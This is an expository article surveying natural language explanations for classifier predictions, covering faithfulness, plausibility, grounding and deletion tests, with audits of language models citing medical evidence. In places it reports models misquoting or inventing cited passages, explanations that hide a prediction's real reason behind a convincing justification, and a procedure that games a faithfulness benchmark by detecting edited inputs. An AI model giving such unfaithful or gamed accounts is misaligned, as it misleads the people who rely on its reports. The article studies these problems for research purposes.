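# Natural language explanations for classifier predictions and the background knowledge they state

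## Classifiers and explanations in words

A classifier is a model that assigns an input one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label a photograph with one of two hundred bird species, or a patient's record with yes or no. A language model, which is a system trained to continue text, counts as a classifier whenever it picks from a given set of answers. In each case the output is a label without a reason. A natural language explanation is free text that gives the reason for the model's prediction, and it can use words that don't appear in the input.

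An explanation in words often has to state background knowledge, because getting from an input to the right label usually depends on general facts that the input leaves out because everyone knows them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) write in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that free text is more expressive than a list of words picked out of the input, especially on complex tasks that need implicit knowledge.

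### Two tasks

Much of the research on such explanations uses natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the premise entails the hypothesis, contradiction if the hypothesis contradicts the premise, and neutral if neither holds.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) put this in plainer terms to build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the largest early collection of such pairs. They showed online workers the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors"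 for entailment, a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick for neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs.

"Definitely" is looser here than in logic. Workers were told to rely on the caption and what they knew about the world, so entailment means what an ordinary reader would take to be true. Both sentences also have to describe the same scene. Without that rule, a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic could be two different boats, and the pair would be neutral instead of a contradiction. People still disagreed about some pairs. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases, but all five matched in only 58%. One pair, about a smiling woman in a costume and a happy woman dressed as a fairy, received all three labels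 from its five labelers. The majority choice was treated as the correct, or "gold", label.

The other task is answering multiple-choice commonsense questions. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, collected 12,247 questions with five answers each and tried to stop the wording from giving the answer away. They started from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, and took one concept with three others that stand in the same relation to it. For example, waterfall, bridge and valley are all places found at a river. A worker wrote a question that only one of the three would fit, and two more wrong answers were added. One of the river questions asks where to stand to see water falling without getting wet. The answer is the bridge, although "waterfall" is much closer to the wording. The question doesn't include the facts that bridges stand above the water and that waterfalls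 soak people. Talmor and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand and found an average of 1.75 kinds of commonsense knowledge per question, most often knowledge of which things are found near each other.

In 2018 the best system in their tests answered 56% of the questions correctly, against 89% for people. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) cites 83.7% as the best accuracy on the version of the questions it uses. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models often beat people on the popular natural language inference datasets. The tasks are therefore much less useful as tests of ability, but they are still good for studying explanations, because almost anyone can tell what a sensible reason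 for the right answer would be.

### The bicycle race

Majumder and colleagues illustrate their explanation system, RExC, with a pair of sentences simple enough to take apart completely.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two men are competing in a bicycle race |
| Hypothesis | People are riding bikes |
| Label | Entailment |
| Selected words | "men", "people", "bicycle race", "riding bikes" |
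| Candidate facts | A bicycle race requires bikes; a race requires riding bikes; a bicycle race needs a helmet; men are people |
| Facts chosen | A bicycle race requires bikes; men are people |
| Explanation | Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes |

The hypothesis has "people" where the premise has "men", and "riding bikes" where the premise has only a race. The selected words include both sides of each pair. Researchers call such a selection an extractive rationale, which is a subset of the input presented as responsible for the prediction. Each of the chosen facts links the two sides of one pair.

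The other two candidates show why someone or something has to choose. Cyclists in a race generally need helmets, but that fact is irrelevant here because the hypothesis doesn't mention helmets. It would be the relevant fact if the hypothesis were "The men have helmets on". The claim that a race requires riding bikes is false, since people also race on foot.

Every word in the finished explanation comes from the premise or the hypothesis except "requires", which expresses the background knowledge. A selection of input words could not have included that word. The explanation does not state that men are people, presumably because readers already know this.

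The other labels need a different kind of reason. With the same premise, "People are riding bikes in the rain" would be neutral, and its explanation would have to say that neither the premise nor common knowledge settles whether it is raining, since races happen in all weathers. "The men are asleep in bed" would be a contradiction, and its explanation would have to say why it is incompatible with the premise.

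Explanations for multiple-choice questions tend to consist entirely of background knowledge. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) asked people to explain the correct answers to questions from CommonsenseQA. In one question, nobody could understand a drunk man, and the possible causes are lower standards, slurred speech and falling down. The recorded explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." This is a general fact that barely refers to the question. It also doesn't address the two wrong answers, even though a drunk man may well fall down too. Writers for ECQA, a later collection of explanations for the same questions, were also asked to cover the wrong answers.

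### Where the idea came from

Early systems that explained their decisions, in medical diagnosis and simulation, worked from hand-written rules, and many of their explanations were filled-in templates. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) instead trained a neural network to write the explanations. Their classifier sorted photographs into 200 species of North American birds, and a text generator then received the image and the predicted species. A caption that mentions a large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, so the explanation had to mention what sets the grebe apart, such as its red eye. To encourage this, Hendricks and colleagues rewarded the generator during training when a second model could recover the species from the sentence alone.

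They also distinguished two kinds of explanation. Introspection, as they called it, describes how the network reached its output, for instance that a certain filter had a high activation. Justification describes how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification, arguing that it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. That is a reasonable choice for a bird guide, but it means the sentence about the red eye was never meant to describe how the network reached its output.

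In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to text. They added explanations written by crowd workers to the SNLI pairs and trained networks to produce both a label and an explanation. An explanation that a person writes for the correct label is called a gold explanation. Some are very good. For a premise in which an adult holds a stick and a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed, the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

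For some years, the standard method was to collect thousands of gold explanations and train a model to imitate them. Large language models made the training optional. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with 8 to 24 examples, each containing a question, the correct answer and an explanation, followed by a new question and answer for it to explain. Given the premise that a dog is carrying an object in the snow, the hypothesis that the dog is asleep in its dog house and the label "false", GPT-3 wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

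Language models can now explain classifications without worked examples in the prompt. Dhaini and colleagues had four language models explain e-SNLI pairs without fine-tuning them for the task, once with four examples in the prompt and once with none. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) prompts Mistral-7B with definitions of the three labels and the two sentences, and requests a label and an explanation in a single reply. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions to 18 models from families such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, including whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will leave soon. Each model gave an answer and an explanation, in random order.

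These similar set-ups produce explanations of different things. In 2021, GPT-3 received the correct label and wrote an argument for it, whether or not it would have chosen that label itself. The models in the 2026 experiment explained their own answers. An explanation from the same model that made the prediction is called a self-explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares self-explanations with explanations by people and by a separate language model. When a model had answered wrongly, the researchers had it write a new explanation for the correct label. Such a text is hard to classify because the model wrote it to explain a prediction it had not made.

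### Plausible, faithful, grounded

The literature has settled on names for several properties that people want in an explanation. Plausibility is how convincingly the explanation justifies the label to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what led the model to its prediction. Grounding is the relation between the knowledge the explanation states and the knowledge the model uses for the prediction.

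A reader can judge plausibility from the text and the input alone, but the other two demands concern a particular model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness as a relationship between one model's internal reasoning and its output. The same sentence can therefore be faithful for one classifier and unfaithful for another. A few imagined classifiers for the bicycle pair illustrate this.

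Suppose a classifier answers "entailment" only because the hypothesis contains the word "people". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that when SNLI workers wrote a sentence that was definitely true given the caption, they often dropped gender or number, so vague words in a hypothesis hint at the label. They also trained a classifier that never saw the premise. Camburu and colleagues report that such a classifier gets 67% of the labels right, while guessing would get about a third. Suppose the imagined classifier also gives the explanation "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes". This explanation is plausible, because it is true and most readers would accept it, but it is not faithful, because the race had no influence on the label. If the premise were "Two men are asleep", this classifier would still answer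 "entailment".

The same classifier could have come with the explanation "The hypothesis contains 'people', and that word usually goes with entailment." This explanation would be faithful but useless as a justification, because no reader would accept it as a reason why these two men are riding bikes. An engineer checking the classifier would still much prefer it to the sentence about the race.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. Imagine a classifier that answers "neutral" for the bicycle pair because it treats "people" as meaning three or more. The explanation "Two men are too few to count as people" would then be faithful. It would also be grounded, since the prediction rests on that supposed fact. But the claim is false, so the reader will reject both the explanation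 and the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry more about the reverse case, in which a convincing explanation hides the factors that influenced the prediction.

Grounding is the least familiar of the three terms and is easily confused with truth. In a talk on their paper, Majumder and colleagues ask that explanations be "grounded into world knowledge", which could mean only that the stated facts are correct. But a correct fact may play no part in a prediction. A classifier might have learned to match "bicycle" with "bikes" without storing anything about what races involve. For the bicycle pair, it would answer "entailment" and produce the usual sentence about what competing requires. That sentence would point to the right words, since "bicycle" and "bikes" decided the label, but the classifier would not have used the fact it states. Changing the premise to "Two men are talking about a bicycle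 race" would show this. The label should then be neutral, because nobody need be riding anything, but the word-matching classifier would still answer "entailment". On a strict reading of the definition, the explanation is also unfaithful. The separate term is useful because the explanation correctly identifies the words behind the prediction but misrepresents the knowledge behind it.

A grounded explanation can also be a poor one for a reader. Suppose a final classifier uses both chosen facts, as it should, and its explanation is "Men are people." The prediction does depend on that fact, but the explanation doesn't account for the bikes. It therefore falls short of what Camburu and colleagues asked of their workers, which was to justify every part of an entailed hypothesis that the premise does not already contain.

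## Selected parts of the input compared with explanations in sentences

The bicycle example had two explanations for the same label. One was a set of words selected from the premise and hypothesis, and the other was a sentence. Only the sentence could state the background knowledge, but a researcher can delete the selected words from the input and see whether the prediction changes.

Majumder and colleagues define an extractive rationale as a minimal sufficient subset of the input. A subset is sufficient if the classifier makes nearly the same prediction from it alone, and minimal if removing any part would make it insufficient. The parts are usually words in a text or small regions of an image. An input can have more than one such subset. For example, if a film review calls the acting superb and the script brilliant, either adjective may be enough for the label "positive". A minimal subset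 would then leave one of them out, even if the classifier had used both.

### How a selector learns

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a system to find the important words without showing it any examples of good selections. They used beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's look, smell and palate from zero to five stars. In one review that gave five stars for look, the selection for that rating should contain "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave out the remarks about aroma.

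The system has two networks. A selector reads the whole review and draws a 1 or a 0 for each word, and a predictor then estimates the rating from the words with a 1. Training adjusts both networks to make this cost small:

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here y is the true rating, ŷ is the predictor's estimate, and zₜ is the 1 or 0 for word t. The first term grows when the kept words are not enough to get the rating right. The second adds λ₁ for every kept word. The third adds λ₂ for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favors whole phrases over scattered words. The researchers choose λ₁ and λ₂.

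The bicycle pair shows how the two penalties interact. Its two sentences are joined into "Two men are competing in a bicycle race People are riding bikes". Keeping "men", "bicycle race", "People" and "riding bikes" gives six kept words and five switches between kept and dropped words. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.01, the penalties total 0.11. Also keeping the "are" between "People" and "riding" adds one word but removes two switches, which lowers the total to 0.10. The selector would therefore tend to keep a word that contributes nothing, so its selections are only approximately minimal.

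Such a selector is awkward to train. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible selections, and the beer reviews average 145 words. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few selections for each review and made those with lower loss more likely. They could not use ordinary gradient training, which makes small changes to a network and follows their effect on the loss, because a choice between 0 and 1 does not change by small amounts.

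Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, got around this with a variable that is nearly binary. They draw a random number between 0 and 1, stretch the range slightly at both ends, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many draws are therefore exactly 0 or 1, so the selector can fully drop or keep words. The rest fall in between, and the draws shift smoothly with the selector's settings, so gradient training works. The expected number of kept words also has an exact formula, so a researcher can set a target such as 13% of the text instead of guessing at λ₁. Majumder and colleagues use the same kind of variable and the same two penalties to choose the words in RExC. They also use this kind of variable to choose among the candidate facts, but without the penalty on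 switches.

Both teams checked their selectors against about a thousand reviews in which annotators had labeled each sentence by topic. Of the words that Lei and colleagues' selector kept for look, 96% came from sentences about look. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Bastings and colleagues' selector reached 98%, 97% and 90% while keeping about the same share of the text. These are good results for selectors trained without the annotations, though finding the right sentence in a beer review is a fairly easy test.

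The design does not guarantee faithfulness, because the selector reads the whole input even though the predictor receives only the selected words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a review that calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed" because that word will make the predictor produce the same label. The highlight would look reasonable but hide the actual reason for the label.

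The selector could encode the label in the pattern of its choices, for instance by keeping words near the start of a text for one label and near the end for another. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on only the pattern of ones and zeros, without any words. On film reviews, it predicted the decisions of a system built by the 2016 method 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern therefore contained information about the decisions, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor used it.

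### Deleting the selection and keeping only the selection

A classifier that reads the whole input needs a separate test of whether the selected parts influenced its prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two measures of whether a model's own selections had influenced its predictions. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label when it sees the full input x, let r be the selection, and let x∖r be the input without it.

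sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the selection remains, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the selection is removed. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a *low* value means that the selection is sufficient. A good selection has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.97 for the review "The acting is superb and the script is brilliant". The scores below for three possible selections from the review are invented but realistic.

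| Selection | Probability from selection alone | Probability without selection | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "superb", "brilliant" | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| "acting", "script" | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The nouns fail the tests of both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. "Superb" alone is sufficient but not comprehensive, because "brilliant" still supports the label when "superb" is removed. Only the two adjectives together do well on both tests. A minimal sufficient subset can therefore be a rather poor account of what the classifier used, so the definition must also require comprehensiveness.

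Neither number is easy to interpret on its own. "The acting is and the script is" is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so some of the drop to 0.52 may come from the broken grammar. Comparing the result with the effect of deleting random words helps account for this.

Deliberate gaming is harder to deal with. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether a classifier has received a full text or an edited one and changes the output accordingly. On a task about the results of medical trials, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the classifier's score on the task itself. Even when the "explanation" was random words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65. A high score is therefore weak evidence if the classifier's builders had a reason to optimize for it.

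### Facts that no selection contains

For beer reviews, a selected part of the input can be enough to explain a rating. For example, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" plainly supports a high rating for look. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue that selections cannot give a full explanation for commonsense questions and natural language inference, because the label in these tasks depends on some fact that is absent from the input.

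One example is the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The possible answers are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The best selection of words from the question is presumably "hamburger with friends", perhaps with "trying to do". Those words don't connect friends with fun, and hamburgers have at least as much to do with the two wrong answers as with the right one. The recorded explanation, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", states the missing connection.

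So the argument holds here, but the sentence does not explain much either. It does little more than restate the answer as a general rule, and it omits the fact that nobody tries to get indigestion, which would eliminate that option. Writers who are free to state any fact do not necessarily state the useful ones, and explanations for such questions are not always enough by themselves to recover the answer.

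The second example comes from e-SNLI. In the premise, a child laughs in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing", and the label is neutral. The crowd worker explained, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

This comparison is slightly unfair to selections because, according to DeYoung and colleagues, e-SNLI allowed annotators to highlight words only in the hypothesis when the label was neutral. They could mark "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" and "child". A selector without that rule could choose all four words, which is much better because a reader can see which words to compare.

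Even so, the four words don't determine the label. The selection in the bicycle pair also included a word from the premise and its counterpart from the hypothesis, "men" and "people", but the label there was entailment. The two selections have the same form, so a reader can tell the cases apart only by knowing that men are people, while a woman in a playground may be an aunt or a babysitter.

Highlighting connections instead of single words could address the complaint that selections miss relations within the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a fact-checking case in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Marking each occurrence separately doesn't show that the match matters, so some newer methods score pairs of words or pairs of longer spans. Such a method could connect "woman" to "mother", but the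 connection wouldn't show that one doesn't imply the other.

The argument shows that selected parts of the input cannot fully *justify* labels on these tasks, but it leaves open whether they can show what decided a prediction. Its first premise is about how to infer the label soundly from the input, and a classifier may reach the label in a different way. For the classifier imagined earlier, which answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains "people", that single word is a nearly complete explanation. A classifier that does use the missing fact has it in its trained weights, so it may well answer "entailment" from "bicycle race" and "riding bikes" alone. The selection would then pass the test of sufficiency, even though it would not explain the label to a person who had never heard of bicycles.

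People mostly agree on which words are relevant, but they have to work out for themselves why those words matter. DeYoung and colleagues measured how well people agree on highlights, correcting for chance, and found scores of 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.62 for commonsense questions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What readers add to a highlight

When an explanation only highlights part of the input, readers fill in how the model used that part without noticing, and they may get it wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research that finds people explain behavior by looking for beliefs and goals behind a chain of causes, and they extend this finding to how people explain models. When a translation system keeps giving "doctor" a masculine form, a user may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs. Similarly, a user who sees a highlight may assume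 that the model first summarized the text and then decided, or that it decided first and then looked for support.

In the hamburger question, someone who sees "hamburger" and "friends" in yellow will probably assume that the model used the fact that people enjoy eating together, as a person would. It may have, or "friends" and "fun" may simply have occurred together often in its training text. The highlight would be identical in both cases, and correct in both, since those words did determine the answer.

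Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that a clearer highlight may be less useful. They compare two highlights for a customer's mixed review of a book holder and judge the clearer one far less useful because the selector has evidently made hidden decisions. They propose changing the order of the steps so that the classifier first predicts from the full text, a selector then looks for evidence for that prediction, and a final step verifies that the evidence supports it. A reader can then treat the highlight as evidence for a decision already made, without having to guess what role it played.

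An explanation in a sentence states the link that a highlight leaves the reader to infer, but the classifier may not have used that link. If the classifier only associated "friends" with "fun", the sentence about having a good time would mislead the reader as the highlight did, and more directly, because the false account would be written out.

### Deletion tests on evidence that language models cite

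The main argument for selecting parts of the input is that anyone with access to the classifier can test the selection by deleting those parts and checking how the prediction changes. An explanatory sentence can't be tested this way directly because it isn't part of the input. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends sufficiency and comprehensiveness to natural language explanations for tasks with images, but this kind of extension requires deciding which change to the input corresponds to a given sentence. There may be no such change if the sentence states only background knowledge.

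As a compromise, language models can give their reasons in free text and cite the parts of the input that those reasons are based on. A researcher can then look up each citation and run the deletion test on it. Two audits from 2026 did this with medical documents and got quite different results.

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) gave two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, the protocols of clinical trials, the plans researchers register before a trial begins. One task was to predict whether the trial would finish or stop early, and the other was to estimate the number of participants. For each task, each model made predictions for 250 protocols and supported each prediction with up to five word-for-word quotes. Shen then deleted the quoted passages, submitted the protocol again, and compared the change in the prediction with the change after deleting the same number of random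 passages of similar length.

For comparison, Shen ran the same test on a probe, a small statistical model that detects named concepts in the protocol, such as a requirement for a specific tumor stage, and adds up their weights. Its explanation lists the five concepts with the largest weights and the passage where the probe detected each one, so it cannot misquote the protocol. These are the results for predicting whether a trial would finish.

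| Model | Change after deleting cited passages | Change after deleting random passages | Predictions that stayed exactly the same | Quotations not located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 0% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 37% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 14% | 16% |

Across both tasks, a search that allowed for small differences in wording failed to find 16% to 19% of the language models' quotations in the protocol. Some of these may be loose paraphrases and others inventions, but a doctor looking for them would not find them.

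The deletion results for the language models are also weak. Deleting the passages they cited had only 1.4 and 1.2 times the effect of deleting random ones, compared with 2.6 times for the probe. The 37% of predictions that did not change probably make deepseek-v4-flash look worse than it is, because the model gave only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of five percent, which would hide small shifts. Rounding is less likely to explain why random deletions had nearly as much effect as deletions of cited passages. On the other task, estimating the number of participants, deleting cited passages had 1.8 to 1.9 times the effect of deleting random ones for all three models, perhaps because a single line, such as a title announcing a feasibility study, can largely determine the estimate. Whether a language model cites the passages it uses seems to depend a good deal on the task.

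Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) conducted the second audit in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*. Their system, Cedar, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads 18 months of records for a young person with diabetes and predicts outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure. With each prediction, it produces a table of evidence with a measurement, its value and the visit in each row.

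They compared 70,246 cited values with the patients' charts, and only 4 failed to match. The check was a little lenient, as it accepted a difference of up to 0.5 or 5%, whichever was larger. For HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar with a treatment goal of under 7%, a cited 7.3% would have matched a recorded 6.9%. Still, invented evidence was clearly very rare. The format may explain much of the difference from Shen's result, since copying a labeled number from a table is easier than reproducing a passage of prose. The two audits also used different models.

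To test whether the cited values affected the predictions, Palacios and colleagues took a smaller sample of 110 predictions with 3,096 cited values and reran Cedar's reasoning step with parts of the record hidden. They modified both ERASER measures. Their sufficiency is 1 minus the change in probability when only the cited values remain, so higher is better. Their comprehensiveness is the share of cited values that change the probability by at least 0.10 when hidden one at a time.

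Sufficiency was 0.95 for both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which means that the prediction moved by 0.05 on average when Cedar was given only the values it had cited. This is less impressive than it sounds because the selection was hardly minimal. Cedar cited about 28 values per prediction, and Palacios and colleagues explain that they avoided deleting them all at once because this would have removed most of the input. Keeping that much of the input should preserve most predictions.

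Comprehensiveness was 0.08 for type 2 and 0.05 for type 1, so very few citations made much difference individually. The review with two adjectives would suggest this result, since other values in the record can support the same prediction when one is missing. The most informative test hid the top-ranked citations together. Hiding the first one moved the prediction by 0.11 on average and hiding the first ten moved it by 0.32, while hiding ten random values moved it by 0.065. That fivefold difference is good evidence that Cedar's predictions depended on the values it ranked highest.

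However, accurate evidence did not make Cedar's mistakes easy to spot. Two pediatric endocrinologists, who both co-wrote the study, read the evidence and reasoning for 63 cases without seeing the outcome. In 29 of the 31 cases that Cedar got wrong, at least one of them made the same mistake.

Deletion tests of this kind cover the cited evidence but not the general facts that connect it to the prediction. In one example from Shen, a language model predicted that a study of rectal cancer would finish, on the grounds that observational studies usually do, but the study stopped early. Deleting the line about the study's design would show whether the prediction depended on that line, but not whether the model had used the general claim about observational studies or only written it down afterwards. That claim was never in the protocol, so there was nothing to delete.

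## Plausibility: does the explanation convince a reader?

Plausibility concerns a reader's judgment of whether an explanation supports the label, which is possible even when a deletion test is not. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) quotes two definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it is "convincing towards the model prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct". Agarwal and colleagues require only that it seem logical and coherent to people, which is a weaker requirement because a coherent text may do little to support the label.

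Plausibility is different from both truth and fluency, as some examples from *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark of explanations for questions about images, show. "Because it's cloudy" may be a true description of a picture, but it doesn't show that the sea isn't calm. "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" is a convincing reason for the answer "surfing" until the reader looks at the picture and sees a dog on the board. How plausible a false explanation seems therefore depends on what the reader can see or already knows. "A man cannot be a man" is grammatical but useless as an explanation. To explain why the answer to a question about good coffee was Mexico, a crowd worker wrote "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country", which is poor English but a fair reason.

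Usefulness also differs from plausibility. In a 2026 thesis, Sun calls it utility and defines it as whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. A plausible explanation can leave its reader worse off, for example by persuading a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Explanations written by people

Researchers often judge a model's explanations by comparing them with gold explanations, so the quality of the gold explanations matters. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues showed each worker the two sentences and the correct label. The worker first highlighted the essential words and then wrote an explanation that had to include at least half of them. Automatic checks rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied either sentence. They also required some words that the worker had not highlighted, because a good explanation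 has to show how the highlighted words are connected, as "requires" does in the bicycle example.

Some workers found shortcuts, such as copying the whole premise and hypothesis of a neutral pair into the template "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". This template fits every neutral pair, so it doesn't explain why a particular pair is neutral. Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, searched the collection for close matches and collected new explanations for the 11% of cases that matched.

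They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving half a mark to an explanation that made only one of two necessary points. The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailment. The grading rule accounts for part of the higher rate for entailment. One incompatibility is enough to explain a contradiction, but an explanation for entailment had to justify everything new in the hypothesis. A strict grader might therefore give the bicycle explanation only half a mark for leaving out that men are people. Workers also had an incentive to write little, and when the hypothesis nearly repeated the premise, they tended to repeat the premise too.

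Rajani and colleagues used a similar procedure for CoS-E, their collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA. One worker per question highlighted words and wrote at least four words of explanation. The researchers replaced explanations such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct" but acknowledged many of the rest were still noisy.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 88% add no background knowledge. For example, one question is why a person would like a large house. The answer is "lots of space", and the recorded explanation is "This word is most relevant". About half of the explanations without background knowledge at least give away the answer, like "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book.

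ECQA was an attempt to provide better explanations for the same questions. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, hired a firm whose annotators listed facts for the right answer and against each wrong one, then combined them into a paragraph. One question is where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options outside, park, roof, tree and air. The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a frisbee as a plastic disc made for skimming through the air, and adds that it can be outside or in a park at any time but ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play.

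Three judges compared the two collections on 100 questions and preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases. They even found ECQA less redundant in 76% of cases, although its explanations average 50 words and those in CoS-E only 7. A general preference for ECQA may have influenced the specific ratings. When judges rated ECQA on its own, they gave full marks in 83% of cases to the facts supporting the right answer, but in only 67% to the facts against the wrong answers. Facts against wrong answers are harder to write. In the frisbee question, for example, the fact given against the park is that a frisbee can be there at any time, which hardly rules it out, since people often play there.

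Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers about 120 questions with explanations from both collections. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations provided background knowledge. This ranking matches the judges' preference, but 30.0% is well above the 12% the researchers counted themselves. The samples differed, but people also seem to have different standards for what counts as knowledge.

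### Why word overlap is a poor measure

The easiest way to evaluate a generated explanation is to compare its wording with that of a gold explanation. BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, measures how many words and short word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained a network to label sentence pairs and explain its labels. Its explanations scored 22.40 against two gold explanations for each pair. A third gold explanation scored 22.51 on average, so by this measure the network was about as good as a person. When the researchers read its output for the first 100 test pairs, they found that it had labeled 80 correctly, but only 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 were correct.

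This can happen with the bicycle pair if the reference is "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes." The explanation "Competing in a bicycle race requires men wearing helmets" shares seven of its nine words and six of its eight pairs of neighboring words with the reference, but it doesn't support the label. "Cyclists need bikes to race" supports the label but shares only two of its five words and no neighboring pairs.

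Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, suggests why a method that works for translation fails here. A source sentence narrowly limits what a correct translation can say, but the answer to an inference problem can be explained much more freely. Each pair in the e-SNLI development set has three gold explanations, and the longest is on average twice as long as the shortest. Good explanations can also give entirely different reasons. *e-ViL* gives the example of a picture of a happy girl, where one explanation might mention her broad smile and another a goal her team has just scored. Both could be correct, yet they would share hardly any words.

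Camburu and colleagues also tested two networks that wrote the explanation before the label. One had a BLEU score of 24.14, with 49.8% of its explanations correct, and the other scored 27.58, with 64.27% correct. BLEU therefore ranked all three networks correctly, but its scale was misleading, because these two scored above the human level of 22.51 even though more than a third of each network's explanations were wrong.

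Automatic measures correlate only weakly with human ratings of individual explanations. *e-ViL* compares ten measures with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations, using a correlation that is 1 if both give the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The best measure, BERTScore, reached 0.293. It compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, so it can give credit for synonyms. The most common version of BLEU reached 0.216 overall, but only 0.038 on questions about film scenes, which often require guesses about people's motives.

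This also weakens a common criticism of CoS-E. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites an experiment in which Narang and colleagues wrote new explanations for CoS-E questions and found very low BLEU scores between the old and new ones. But two sets of excellent explanations could also have little wording in common. The hand count by Sun and colleagues is much better evidence that the collection is poor.

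### Scores from human raters

Since automatic measures are unreliable, researchers ask people to rate explanations. *e-ViL* provides a standard procedure. A rater first answers the question about the image, then sees a gold explanation and a generated one, without knowing which is which, and decides whether each justifies the answer. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The researchers discard the ratings if the rater answered the question incorrectly.

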